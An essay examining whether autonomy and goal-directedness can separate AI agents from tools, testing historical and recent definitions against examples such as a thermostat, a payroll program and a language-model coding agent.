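# Autonomy and Goal-Directedness as Definitions of an AI Agent, and Whether They Separate Agents from Tools

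## What is meant by an agent and by a tool?

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is roughly a system that acts in pursuit of goals, while a tool is a system for which someone else decides the purpose and when to use it. Researchers usually add that an agent has some autonomy, meaning some independence in how it acts. These definitions are hard to apply to particular machines. A household thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the boiler on and off to hold the room at 20 °C without human help. A coding agent, which is a program built around a language model (software that generates text), reads through faulty software, edits the files and reruns the tests until they pass, sometimes also without human help. Both systems sense something, act on it and reach a target. Yet most people would call only the coding agent an agent, which raises the question of what test would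 distinguish the two.

Any such test has to start by drawing a boundary between a system and its environment. The system is whatever one has chosen to ask about, and its environment is everything outside it that it senses or affects. The thermostat's environment includes the air in the room and the boiler, while the coding agent's includes a directory of files, a command line and the person who typed the request. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action given what it observes, and the rule may involve chance. The thermostat's policy is to switch the boiler on below 19.5 °C, switch it off above 20.5 °C, and leave it alone in between. Nobody can write out the coding agent's policy in that way, because it depends on the billions of numbers that make up the language model, and the same request can lead to different edits on different days.

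A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For the thermostat, the function could be minus the difference, in degrees, between the room's temperature and 20 °C, so that a room at 17 °C scores −3 and a room at 20 °C scores 0, the maximum. No part of the thermostat computes this function, and an outsider can fit some utility function to almost any behaviour. Much of the argument about goal-directedness (how far a system's behaviour serves to bring about some outcome) is about what would make such a function more than the outsider's invention.

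An operational definition tells an assessor what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use agents, notes that no agreed definition of an agent exists and operationally defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Here "tool" has the engineers' sense of a function that a language model can call, not the sense in which people contrast tools with agents. An assessor can therefore check whether an AI system qualifies by looking at what it can call. The definition is workable, but it excludes a thermostat only through the words "AI system", so the reason a thermostat does not count depends on what those words mean.

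### Three ways of predicting what a system will do

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting behaviour, and people on every side of the argument about agents still use them. He introduced them in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) using the example of a chess computer, and later discussed alarm clocks, clams and thermostats in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981).

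Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material state and the laws of nature, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. To predict an old-fashioned thermostat, one needs to know only that it contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms and breaks an electrical contact. The strategy works in principle for everything, but for a chess computer it would mean tracing energy through the whole machine until a move comes out, which Dennett called "a pointless and herculean labor". Its everyday use is for breakdowns, such as when a computer won't respond because it has flood water in it.

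Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. A more detailed prediction can describe individual gears without specifying their metal. Such predictions are reliable only while the thing works as designed. Dennett remarks that one has to go back to physics to predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

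Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett's chess computer was too complicated for even its designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent did best to work out the strongest move and expect that one. We can predict a coding agent's behaviour in the same way, without knowing anything about the numbers inside the model. If it is told to make a failing test pass, it will probably open the test, look for the code under test, change it and run the test again. The essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that programmers understand ordinary software through its design, but that the intentional stance is the best tool available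 for explaining the behaviour of language models.

The intentional stance works, a little, for nearly everything, so it does not by itself separate agents from other things. We can say that a thermostat turns the boiler off once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett gives the example of a fully rational lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Anyone who reasons this way will correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett's answer is that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what it would do. This excludes the lectern but raises a new problem, because an engineer who fully understands a thermostat also gains nothing from attributing beliefs to it, and a sufficiently clever Martian might gain nothing from attributing beliefs to us. Whether something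 is a believer would then depend on how much the observer understands, which Dennett thought intolerable. He held that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would succeed is an objective fact.

### What people mean by a tool

The contrast with tools owes much to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* uses Google Maps as its model of a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user follows it, changes the settings or ignores it. For Karnofsky, an agent would make the same calculation and then execute the result. *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, defines tool AI more loosely as AI that its creators build to use and that does not act or seek goals on its own.

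People draw at least three contrasts between agents and tools, and they switch between them. Karnofsky's is a difference of kind, between a program that displays its answer and one that acts on it. Others see a difference of degree. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) place humans at the high end of agency, with several senses and conflicting drives, and a thermostat at the low end, with one or two senses and a single action. Showing that a coding agent is far less agent-like than a person therefore does not show that it is a tool, because something with little agency can still be an agent.

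The remaining contrast is between something that is used and something that acts for itself. This contrast causes the most confusion, because in ordinary English an agent is very often somebody who acts for another. An estate agent, for example, sells a client's house on the client's terms, but nobody considers the agent a tool. Franklin and Graesser separate this use of the word from the plainer one, in which an agent is one who acts. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* similarly reads Karnofsky as separating whether a system reports its plan or carries it out from whose utility it serves.

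A coding agent is a tool by the loose definition, because a person gives it the task and decides when to start it. In a 2026 report on who uses its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic refers to "the tool" in one sentence and to directing "an agent" in the next. These uses are consistent if "tool" means a thing people use and "agent" means a thing that acts. But then the same thing can be both, so a definition meant to separate agents from tools has to rest on something else.

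### Six test cases

Six systems cover most of the ground on which people disagree.

- A thermostat, of the plain wall-mounted sort: one sensor, one switch, and a target temperature that the householder sets. It learns nothing.
- A payroll program. Someone starts it at the end of the month; it reads hours and pay rates, works out the wages, writes the payment file and stops. Franklin and Graesser return to this example again and again, and they also ask what would change if the program called itself on a certain day of the month.
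- A nightly backup script. A timer starts it at two in the morning, and it copies every file that has changed since the previous night. Franklin and Graesser describe a near relative, a file-backup component of a program that lives in a Unix file system, and count it as an agent in its own right because it runs continuously and affects what it senses next.
- A route planner like Karnofsky's, which displays a route and leaves the driving to someone else.
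- A language-model workflow, in which the author's code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a program that has a model write an outline, checks the outline against some criteria, and then has a model write the document.
- A language-model coding agent, in which the model's output determines the next step. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, runs whatever command the model has produced, feeds back the result and goes round again until the model reports that it has finished or the program hits a limit on the number of rounds. Sometimes it stops to ask a person for approval.

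Whether Claude Code asks the user before it acts depends on its permission mode, and Anthropic's documentation lists several. When Anthropic published its study of autonomy in February 2026, the default mode required the user to approve each action. New users nonetheless let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August new sessions on most subscription plans have by default used an automated check instead of the user's approval. The language model can be the same in either mode, so Claude Code is a good case for asking whether agency belongs to the model, to the program around it, or to the arrangement between the program and its user.

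Almost anyone would call the payroll program and the route planner tools, and a coding agent that works unattended is an agent if any existing software is. People ordinarily call the thermostat a tool too, though Franklin and Graesser accept it as an agent. The backup script and the workflow are harder to classify, because the script needs less human attention than most coding agents do, and the workflow may contain the same language model as the coding agent.

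### What a separating definition must do

A definition that separates agents from tools should at least classify the clear cases correctly, which is harder than it sounds. Franklin and Graesser set out to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. Their definition excludes a payroll program, but they concede that a thermostat meets every condition and that the resulting class is probably too large to be useful as it stands. A definition that counts a thermostat as an agent may still be good for other purposes, but it does not separate agents from tools in the way most people intended.

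Different assessors should also reach the same answer. Franklin and Graesser quote an IBM white paper from the 1990s in which agents work for a user "with some degree of independence or autonomy", and they ask whether the phrase would cover a payroll program. One assessor will say that a program that starts itself every month has some independence, while another will say it has none because a programmer chose the date. Neither is mistaken about the program. They disagree because the phrase doesn't specify how much independence an agent needs or what it must be independent from.

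Finally, the verdict should not change when someone merely redescribes the same system. Franklin and Graesser point out that every program is an agent if sensing means receiving input, acting means producing output, and the environment is whatever lies at the other end. The coding agent also shows how the description can affect the verdict. If the system is the language model alone, it takes in text and gives out text, much as the route planner takes in a destination and gives out a route. If the system includes the scaffold, it edits files and runs commands, though nothing in the machine has changed. (Turning off the approval prompts does alter the system, so a new verdict might be proper.) Agreement among assessors does not guarantee this kind of stability, since a committee can agree simply by adopting one description by convention. Some researchers think that no definition can meet this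 demand. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a prior choice of description.

Research results depend on which systems count as agents. The programmer Simon Willison complains that most people who use the word "agent" seem to assume that everyone else shares their definition (Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a note on Anthropic's guide of the same name). Anthropic itself has used different definitions. In its guide, it reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process, which excludes workflows. The definition in its 2026 study would seem to include a workflow whose model can call an outside service. A figure for how often agents do something risky could differ between the two definitions solely because they cover different systems.

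The same problem arises in oversight. A company that requires human sign-off for "agents" has to know whether the rule covers only the coding agent, or also the workflow and the backup script, which can overwrite good files with bad ones every night. It also has to know whether the rule still covers the coding agent once it asks for permission.

The distinction between agents and tools matters most in arguments about risk. Karnofsky argued that a very capable AI running as a tool would be far safer than one running as an agent, because a program that only displays its calculations has no reason to mislead the person reading them. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this option. If the distinction is real, building tools could provide much of the benefit of advanced AI with less of the danger. But if the same program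 counts as a tool or an agent depending on who describes it, the advice to build only tools gives engineers very little guidance.

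## How has AI research defined an agent?

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word in AI research back to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues. They described their basic unit of computation, the actor, as an active agent that performs its part "on cue according to a script", which sounds more like a tool. By the mid-1990s, researchers wanted agents to do nearly the opposite, and later authors still build on four definitions from those years.

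The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Under its definition, an agent is whatever "can be viewed as" sensing its surroundings and changing them with effectors, the parts or commands it uses to act. This definition requires neither goals nor autonomy. The words "can be viewed as" also let the observer decide what counts as an agent. This seems deliberate, since Franklin and Graesser quote Russell and Norvig as calling the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide everything into agents and non-agents. Bent credits the same textbook with a longer definition, in which an agent also operates autonomously, persists for a long time, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. A thermostat meets the first definition but not the second, because it creates no goals, so two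 authors can cite the same textbook and disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, also writing in 1995, made autonomy and goals part of the definition. She defined autonomous agents as computer systems that operate in a "complex dynamic environment", sense it and act in it autonomously, and thereby achieve the goals or tasks that their designers had in mind. Because these goals are the designer's, a payroll program has them too, as does anything else built for a purpose.

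Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, separated a weak notion of an agent from a stronger one. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it runs without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has "some kind of control" over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people, in some agent language;
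- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and does not only respond to what happens.

The stronger notion, which Wooldridge and Jennings found mainly among AI researchers, also requires that people describe or build the system using concepts such as belief, intention and obligation. This requirement brings in Dennett's intentional stance and its difficulty with simple objects. Just as Dennett could apply the stance to a lectern, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham showed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent. To exclude such cases, Wooldridge and Jennings reserve "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs the intentional stance. They concede that observers need the stance less as they learn more about a system, which makes agency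 depend on the observer's knowledge, a dependence Dennett thought intolerable.

### The payroll test

Franklin and Graesser wrote their 1996 paper because colleagues who heard about their work on autonomous agents kept replying that agents sounded just like computer programs. They collected ten existing definitions of an agent and tested several of them against an ordinary payroll program.

Russell and Norvig's definition fails to separate agents from other programs, because every program qualifies if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Franklin and Graesser found it unclear whether Maes's "complex dynamic environment" would exclude a payroll program. They also argued that a payroll program with a graphical interface and "a decidedly primitive communication language" might have the social ability that Wooldridge and Jennings required. Some other definitions did exclude ordinary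 programs, but they were very restrictive. One required agents to hold dialogues and negotiate. Another, by José Brustoloni, required action in the real world, which excludes all software. Franklin and Graesser kept the idea, from researchers at Apple, that an agent must be persistent.

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system "situated within and a part of an environment". The system must sense its environment and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions must affect what it senses later. They warned that any such definition must fail in borderline cases, because only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries.

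Two parts of this definition exclude the payroll program. Its output would not normally affect what it senses later, because printing this month's wages does not change next month's timesheets. It also lacks continuity over time, because it runs once and "then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". Franklin and Graesser believed that most ordinary programs fail one or both of these conditions, even under a broad definition of their environment. The task alone does not determine whether a program is an agent. They wrote that a spell checker that runs when the writer asks for it is typically not an agent, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might well be one.

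Both reasons for excluding a payroll program are weaker than they look. A payroll program that keeps a running total of each employee's tax for the year will read next month a number that it wrote this month. Its output then affects its later input, though nobody would think this made it an agent. The continuity requirement could also exclude a coding agent, which stops when it has finished a task and does nothing until someone calls it again. The coding agent meets the requirement only if continuity is judged within a single run, where it edits a file, reads the resulting error message and edits again. But a single run of the payroll program also takes some time, and the definition sets no minimum duration.

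Autonomy and goals do little to separate agents from other programs in this definition. Franklin and Graesser left out the word "autonomy" because they thought that anything pursuing its own agenda acts autonomously, even an agent whose only drive is to obey a particular person. They also allowed the agenda to consist of goals that somebody else had designed in. By that standard, the payroll program has an agenda, which is to pay the staff correctly, and only the requirements of feedback and continuity exclude it.

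A thermostat runs all day, and when it switches on the boiler it changes the temperature that it will measure next. Franklin and Graesser therefore had to count it as an agent, along with bacteria. They responded by adding requirements for particular purposes, which define narrower categories such as planning agents and learning agents. The thermostat is neither. These categories give researchers a tidier vocabulary, but researchers still have to define what counts as planning or learning.

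### Five things to describe

When Franklin and Graesser presented the paper, Charles Petrie, a member of the discussion panel, pressed them for an operational version of the definition. They added a section to the published paper as a first step toward one. They proposed describing an autonomous agent by its environment, sensing capabilities, actions, drives (the built-in preferences that its goals serve) and action-selection architecture (the mechanism that determines what it does next).

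They modeled the environment mathematically as a set *X* of all its possible states and a rule *T* that takes each state to the next. *T* includes both the changes the agent makes and everything else that happens. The agent's sensors detect only part of the current state, just as a thermostat registers one temperature and nothing else about a house.

The payroll program shows why the five items do not amount to a test. Its environment is the company's records, it senses hours and pay rates, and its action is to write a payment file. Its drive is to pay everyone the right amount, and its action-selection mechanism is a few pages of arithmetic. The program fits every heading even though Franklin and Graesser had just excluded it, because the list omits the feedback and continuity requirements that it failed. They had claimed only that it should be possible to describe any autonomous agent in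 this way, which does not imply that everything described in this way is an autonomous agent. The item on drives gives an assessor the least guidance. They wrote that some drives are not written down anywhere in the system and that an observer has to infer them, but they supplied no procedure for doing so.

Their notation could express a real test of feedback, although they did not build one. The test would start the environment twice from the same state, once with the system acting and once with its actions blocked, and compare what the system's sensors register later. In a house at 17 °C on a cold day, a working thermostat will soon register 20 °C, while a disconnected one will register 16 °C. Blocking the payroll program's output would not change next month's timesheets, though later ones would change if unpaid staff stopped coming to work. The result therefore depends on how much of the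 world one counts as the program's environment and how long one waits.

### Definitions for language-model agents

After 2020, authors writing about language models mostly stopped asking what separates an agent from a program and started asking what separates one from a chatbot. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic AI systems as able to take actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time", without their behaviour having been specified in advance. The second condition is a promising way to separate agents from tools, because a programmer specifies exactly when a thermostat switches the boiler and which files a backup script copies, but nobody specifies which edits a coding agent should make.

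Shavit and colleagues saw "no clear line" between agents and systems such as GPT-4, and proposed describing systems by their degree of "agenticness". A system's agenticness increases with how hard its goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it copes with the unexpected and how little supervision it needs.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also declined to give a yes-or-no definition. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, and worded every one as a matter of degree:

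- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

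Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write the review, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They left autonomy off their list because they thought the word combines things they wanted to keep separate. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a follow-up with Chan as first author, puts systems that only help people decide, or that produce output without acting in the world, at the low end of a scale of agency. Karnofsky's tool, which displays its answer and stops, therefore falls at the bottom of that scale.

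Other authors returned to definitions that a system either meets or fails. Masterman, Sawtell and colleagues (2024), in *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures*, define AI agents as "language model-powered entities able to plan and take actions" to carry out goals over multiple iterations. They adopt a "brain", perception and action as the minimum components. The thermostat, the payroll program and the backup script do not qualify, since none contains a language model. Requiring a particular component also has odd results. The definition excludes Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, although Shavit and colleagues count it among the earlier agentic systems.

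This definition requires planning and action toward goals but does not mention autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) adopted it for an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make language-model agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, stored memories and permission to run commands. They could also start work on their own through periodic check-ins and scheduled jobs, but they rarely did so and kept asking their human operators for detailed instructions. Both mechanisms were faulty for part of the study, though the pattern continued after they were repaired. All of the agents still met the definition despite relying on their operators in this way.

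In *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent software, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) offer what they call an operational definition. An agent must be controlled by a language model, keep its state between interactions, make multi-step plans for goals that the user specifies, call external tools, and have enough autonomy to act without human approval at every step. An assessor can check most of these conditions by reading the system's configuration. A coding agent fails the autonomy condition if its user has to approve every action, but meets it if the user turns that setting off. Li and colleagues exclude older kinds of automation because they contain no AI, so even a backup script that runs unattended for ten years does not count as an agent.

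Xu's survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent by its parts: a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) combined with reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. The OECD's 2026 article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* returns to wording similar to that of the 1990s. In its definition, AI agents perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt as circumstances change.

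The table shows which features each definition explicitly requires. A dash means the definition does not mention the feature, even if most systems that meet the definition would have it.

| Definition | Sensing | Acting | Autonomy | Goals | Persistence | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Maes (1995) | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
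| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Franklin and Graesser | yes | yes | implied by "own agenda" | yes | yes | – | – |
| Shavit and colleagues | – | yes | behaviour not specified in advance | yes | yes | – | – |
| Chan and colleagues | – | by degree | by degree, as directness of impact | by degree | – | by degree | – |
| Masterman and colleagues | yes | yes | – | yes | multiple iterations | yes | – |
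| Li and colleagues | – | yes | no approval at every step | yes | stored state | yes | – |
| Xu | – | tool use | – | – | memory | yes | – |
| OECD | yes | yes | a degree | yes | – | – | adaptation |

Every row of the table includes acting, but Franklin and Graesser's objection applies to this feature, because every program acts if output counts as action. Goals and autonomy are the next most common features, so most of these definitions depend heavily on them to distinguish an agent from any other program.

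### Two words that nobody measures

Reviews of the literature also find that autonomy and goal-directedness are the features most often attributed to agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) narrowed more than 3,000 papers from 2020 to 2025 down to 21 peer-reviewed works on agentic AI and listed the features that each work attributes to such systems. Complex goals appear in 16 of the works, autonomy in 15, adaptability and interaction with an environment in 14 each, and learning in 13. Only 9 mention coordination among several agents. A second group of works, mostly by legal scholars, uses "agent" to mean someone who acts for a principal, as an estate agent does, and examines who is liable when things go wrong.

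The exact ranking means little, because one of the search phrases contained the word "autonomous" and Raji and Bashir credited some works with features they inferred from the text as a whole. They do not list *Visibility into AI Agents* under autonomy, although its introduction opens with systems of "greater autonomy". Their description of autonomy also includes the abilities to perceive, learn and plan, which overlap with other entries on the list. Still, a majority of the works name both goals and autonomy, and a separate review had similar results. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of an OECD working paper, all 18 sources reviewed in the working paper mention objectives and outputs, and autonomy is also prevalent.

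Few of these authors explain how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent. Recent definitions use almost the same vague wording as IBM's white paper did thirty years ago. The OECD refers to "a degree of autonomy", and Singapore's government, in the January 2026 framework that Raji and Bashir quote, writes that agents usually have "some degree of independent planning and action taking". Franklin and Graesser asked whether IBM's wording covers a payroll program, and the same question applies to both of these phrases.

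Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent and conclude that autonomy is key to all of them, but that the field has no standard way to classify or measure a system's autonomy. The first conclusion is too broad, because the seven include Russell and Norvig's definition, which mentions sensors and effectors but does not use the word "autonomy".

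Goals receive even less scrutiny. Shavit and colleagues assume in a footnote that an agentic system can be modelled as having goals, and they count a set of instructions from the user as a goal. This assumption is reasonable for recommending safety practices, which was their purpose, but it doesn't help decide what is an agent, because a thermostat can also be modelled as having a goal. Chan and colleagues' phrase "as if" has the same problem, since it doesn't specify who judges the resemblance or how. Li and colleagues' condition on approval is closer to a measurement, but it measures what the user has permitted. Two coding agents with identical settings would meet it equally, even if one of them stopped every few minutes to ask for help.

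### A "noise" term

Wooldridge and Jennings reported Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They did not think this had to be a problem, since people can build useful systems without agreeing on terminology. But they warned that unless researchers discussed the matter, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to misuse and liable to confuse the research community.

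Bent argues that the term has since lost its usefulness. Two papers from one leading AI conference in 2024 have "agents" in their titles but use methods that have little in common. In one, language models arranged in a hierarchy make medical decisions. In the other, agents learn by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Companies also define the term differently. Anthropic's guide calls a system an agent only if the model directs its own process, while the software company LangChain applies the word to any system in which a language model decides an application's control flow, meaning the order in which its steps run. The news site VentureBeat defined agents as software that can reason and perform business tasks using generative AI. Bent adds that competing benchmarks each test the aspects of agents their makers had in mind, so a good score on one may not predict a good score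 on another.

These examples are well chosen, but they are not a survey, and they are better evidence of how widely usage varies than of how much harm the variation does. Researchers who read both conference papers would be unlikely to confuse a medical pipeline with a game of hide and seek. Some practitioners have also settled on a meaning that suits them. Willison (2025), for example, defines agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

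The risk is greater where people outside the field have to apply the word. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes an agent in computing as software or a system that carries out tasks with varying levels of sophistication and automation, and gives automatic stock ordering as its example. By that definition, the payroll program is an agent. Bent reports that policy writers have already cited an advocacy group's definition in which one dimension is how far the user has authorised a system to represent them. That cannot be determined by inspecting the software alone. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares legal definitions with how such systems work, argues that because lawmakers treat autonomy as a matter of degree, their rules miss the things that determine what an agent can do, such as its system prompt (its standing instructions), the services it has permission to call, and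 the code that controls when the model is called again.

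## Does any meaning of autonomy separate agents from tools?

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first described city-states that governed themselves. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003), in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, call it one of the "most used but least operationalised words" in the study of agents. Depending on the researcher, an autonomous agent must be independent of human supervision, of its designer's knowledge or of whoever sets its goals. At least five meanings are in use, and which machines count as autonomous depends heavily on the meaning chosen.

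### Independence from what?

The most common meaning of autonomy is still the one Wooldridge and Jennings used, which is chiefly freedom from direct intervention. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of an AI textbook, calls an agent autonomous if it acts in the world without human intervention, and semi-autonomous if it has a person in the loop. Ranisch and Salloch (2026) quote a 2026 definition of autonomy in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* as the ability to function "with minimal or no human intervention after deployment". This requirement is easy to meet. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994) conceded in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* that if an agent is anything that acts rationally and without intervention, one can consistently describe a transistor as an agent.

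Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defined autonomy as independence from an agent's designer rather than from its operator. According to *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on the textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts (sensor input) and learning. A machine could therefore run for years without human intervention and still have no autonomy, if its designer had settled everything it does beforehand. Raji and Bashir found that many of the writers they reviewed on the governance of agentic AI still relied on this definition.

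The "own agenda" that Franklin and Graesser required may consist of a designer's goals, so "own" cannot mean "self-made".

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) required an autonomous agent to be able to generate its own goals. They sorted everything in the world into three nested classes, which they defined in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. An object is anything with a set of features and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can give rise to goals. For example, greed is a motivation because it describes no particular state of the world but can produce the goal of robbing a bank.

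Luck and d'Inverno use "agent" for anything that serves another's purpose, as an estate agent does. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, and a rock is one while a camper hammers tent pegs with it. When nobody is using them, they are just objects. What most people call a tool is therefore an agent in this framework, and the main distinction is between agents and autonomous agents, which generate their own goals. The framework needs autonomous agents because the chain would never end if every agent got its goals from another. Luck and d'Inverno treat the ability to generate goals as all or nothing.

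Critics of the idea that AI systems have agency define it even more strictly. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In Rehak's view, AI systems have none of these. People set their "intentions" from outside, and any unpredictability comes from random settings that developers chose to include. On this view, an AI system is a complicated tool, and calling it an agent draws attention away from the company that built or bought it.

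### The six systems under each meaning

The table applies the five meanings to the six test cases. The agenda column leaves out Franklin and Graesser's other requirements, feedback and continuity, because the question here is whether autonomy alone separates agents from tools.

| System | No intervention | Own experience | Own agenda | Own goals | Own intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes | no | no |
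| Payroll program | yes, once started | no | yes | no | no |
| Backup script | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Route planner | yes, while calculating | no | yes | no | no |
| Workflow | yes, once started | only if training counts | yes | no | no |
| Coding agent | only with approvals off | within a run, or if training counts | yes | subgoals only | no |

The first meaning of autonomy is freedom from intervention, and only the coding agent can fail to meet it. In a cautious permission mode, a coding agent asks before every command, whereas a thermostat never asks permission. If this kind of autonomy defined an agent, the thermostat would rank above a coding agent in that mode.

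If autonomy means relying on experience, whether a system is autonomous depends on what counts as its own experience. A language model's behaviour owes far more to the text it was trained on than to rules its designers wrote, so it arguably relies on experience already. But the workflow may contain the same model, which would make it just as autonomous as the coding agent. If only learning during use counts, neither system is autonomous, because the model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. A reading between these two would count what happens within a single run, as when the coding agent changes course after an error message. Whether that counts as learning is a question about the system's structure more than its independence.

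A coding agent also sets itself subgoals. If told to make a failing test pass, it may decide to update an outdated library first. Luck and d'Inverno would not count this as autonomy, since the subgoal serves a goal the agent adopted from its user.

### The dilemma

The table supports an argument against using autonomy to separate agents from tools:

1. A meaning of autonomy separates agents from tools only if the clear agents have autonomy in that sense and the clear tools lack it.
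2. A thermostat is a clear tool, and a coding agent that works unattended is a clear agent.
3. On the weak meanings (acting without intervention, having an agenda), the thermostat has autonomy. So does the backup script.
4. On the strong meanings (learning from experience during use, generating one's own goals, acting from one's own intentions), the coding agent lacks autonomy, because its goals come from a user and its model does not change in use.
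5. Every meaning of autonomy is either weak or strong in this way.
6. Therefore no meaning of autonomy, taken alone, separates agents from tools.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Franklin and Graesser reject the second because they count the thermostat as an agent. Rehak also rejects it, but because he denies that the coding agent is one. Both positions are consistent, but Franklin and Graesser's class of agents includes things that most people call tools, and Rehak's includes no existing software. The argument is aimed at people who want to count the coding agent as an agent but not the thermostat.

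Luck and colleagues make the same division, between a strong view, on which autonomy is the ability to generate goals, and a weak view that equates it with independence. They prefer the strong view in theory but allow that independence is a useful approximation in practice, because it comes in degrees and an engineer can adjust it. They also have good reason to keep the two apart, since an agent that needs help to reach a goal has lost some independence but may still have chosen the goal, as when a person hires a plumber.

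The fourth and fifth premises are the most open to dispute. The example of an imaginary servant in Franklin and Graesser's paper gives a reason to doubt the fourth.

### The agent who obeys George

Franklin and Graesser imagined an agent whose only drive is to do whatever a man named George says. The agent asks George what to do, then does it. Both acts come from that drive, so Franklin and Graesser concluded that the agent acts autonomously and pursues its own agenda. They considered the agent "quite useless" and placed it on the fuzzy boundary of their definition, but kept the example because it made a theoretical point.

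The case shows that, on this account, an agenda is an agent's "own" if the drive behind it is inside the agent, no matter who put it there or who benefits. This excludes a radio-controlled car, because every turn comes from the handset, but it excludes little else. Even a perfectly obedient agent can be autonomous. George decides what his follower does and when, just as a user does with a tool. If the follower still counts as autonomous, autonomy cannot be what separates agents from tools.

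A coding agent is quite close to George's follower. Its developers trained it to do what users ask, it begins by reading the request, and it has proved useful. So whether obedience can be an agent's own agenda is now a practical question as well as a theoretical one.

A stricter test might count an agenda as an agent's own only so far as it survives a change of instructions, but this test makes the backup script more autonomous than a coding agent. If George reversed all his orders, everything his follower did would reverse too, except the consulting, and if George stopped giving orders, the follower would wait. A human assistant has more of an agenda of her own, since she would refuse some orders and go home at six. A coding agent has a little, since it may run the tests without being told to, or decline to write malicious software whoever asks. The backup script has far more than the coding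 agent, because nobody gives it instructions after installation and it copies the changed files every night regardless of what anyone wants.

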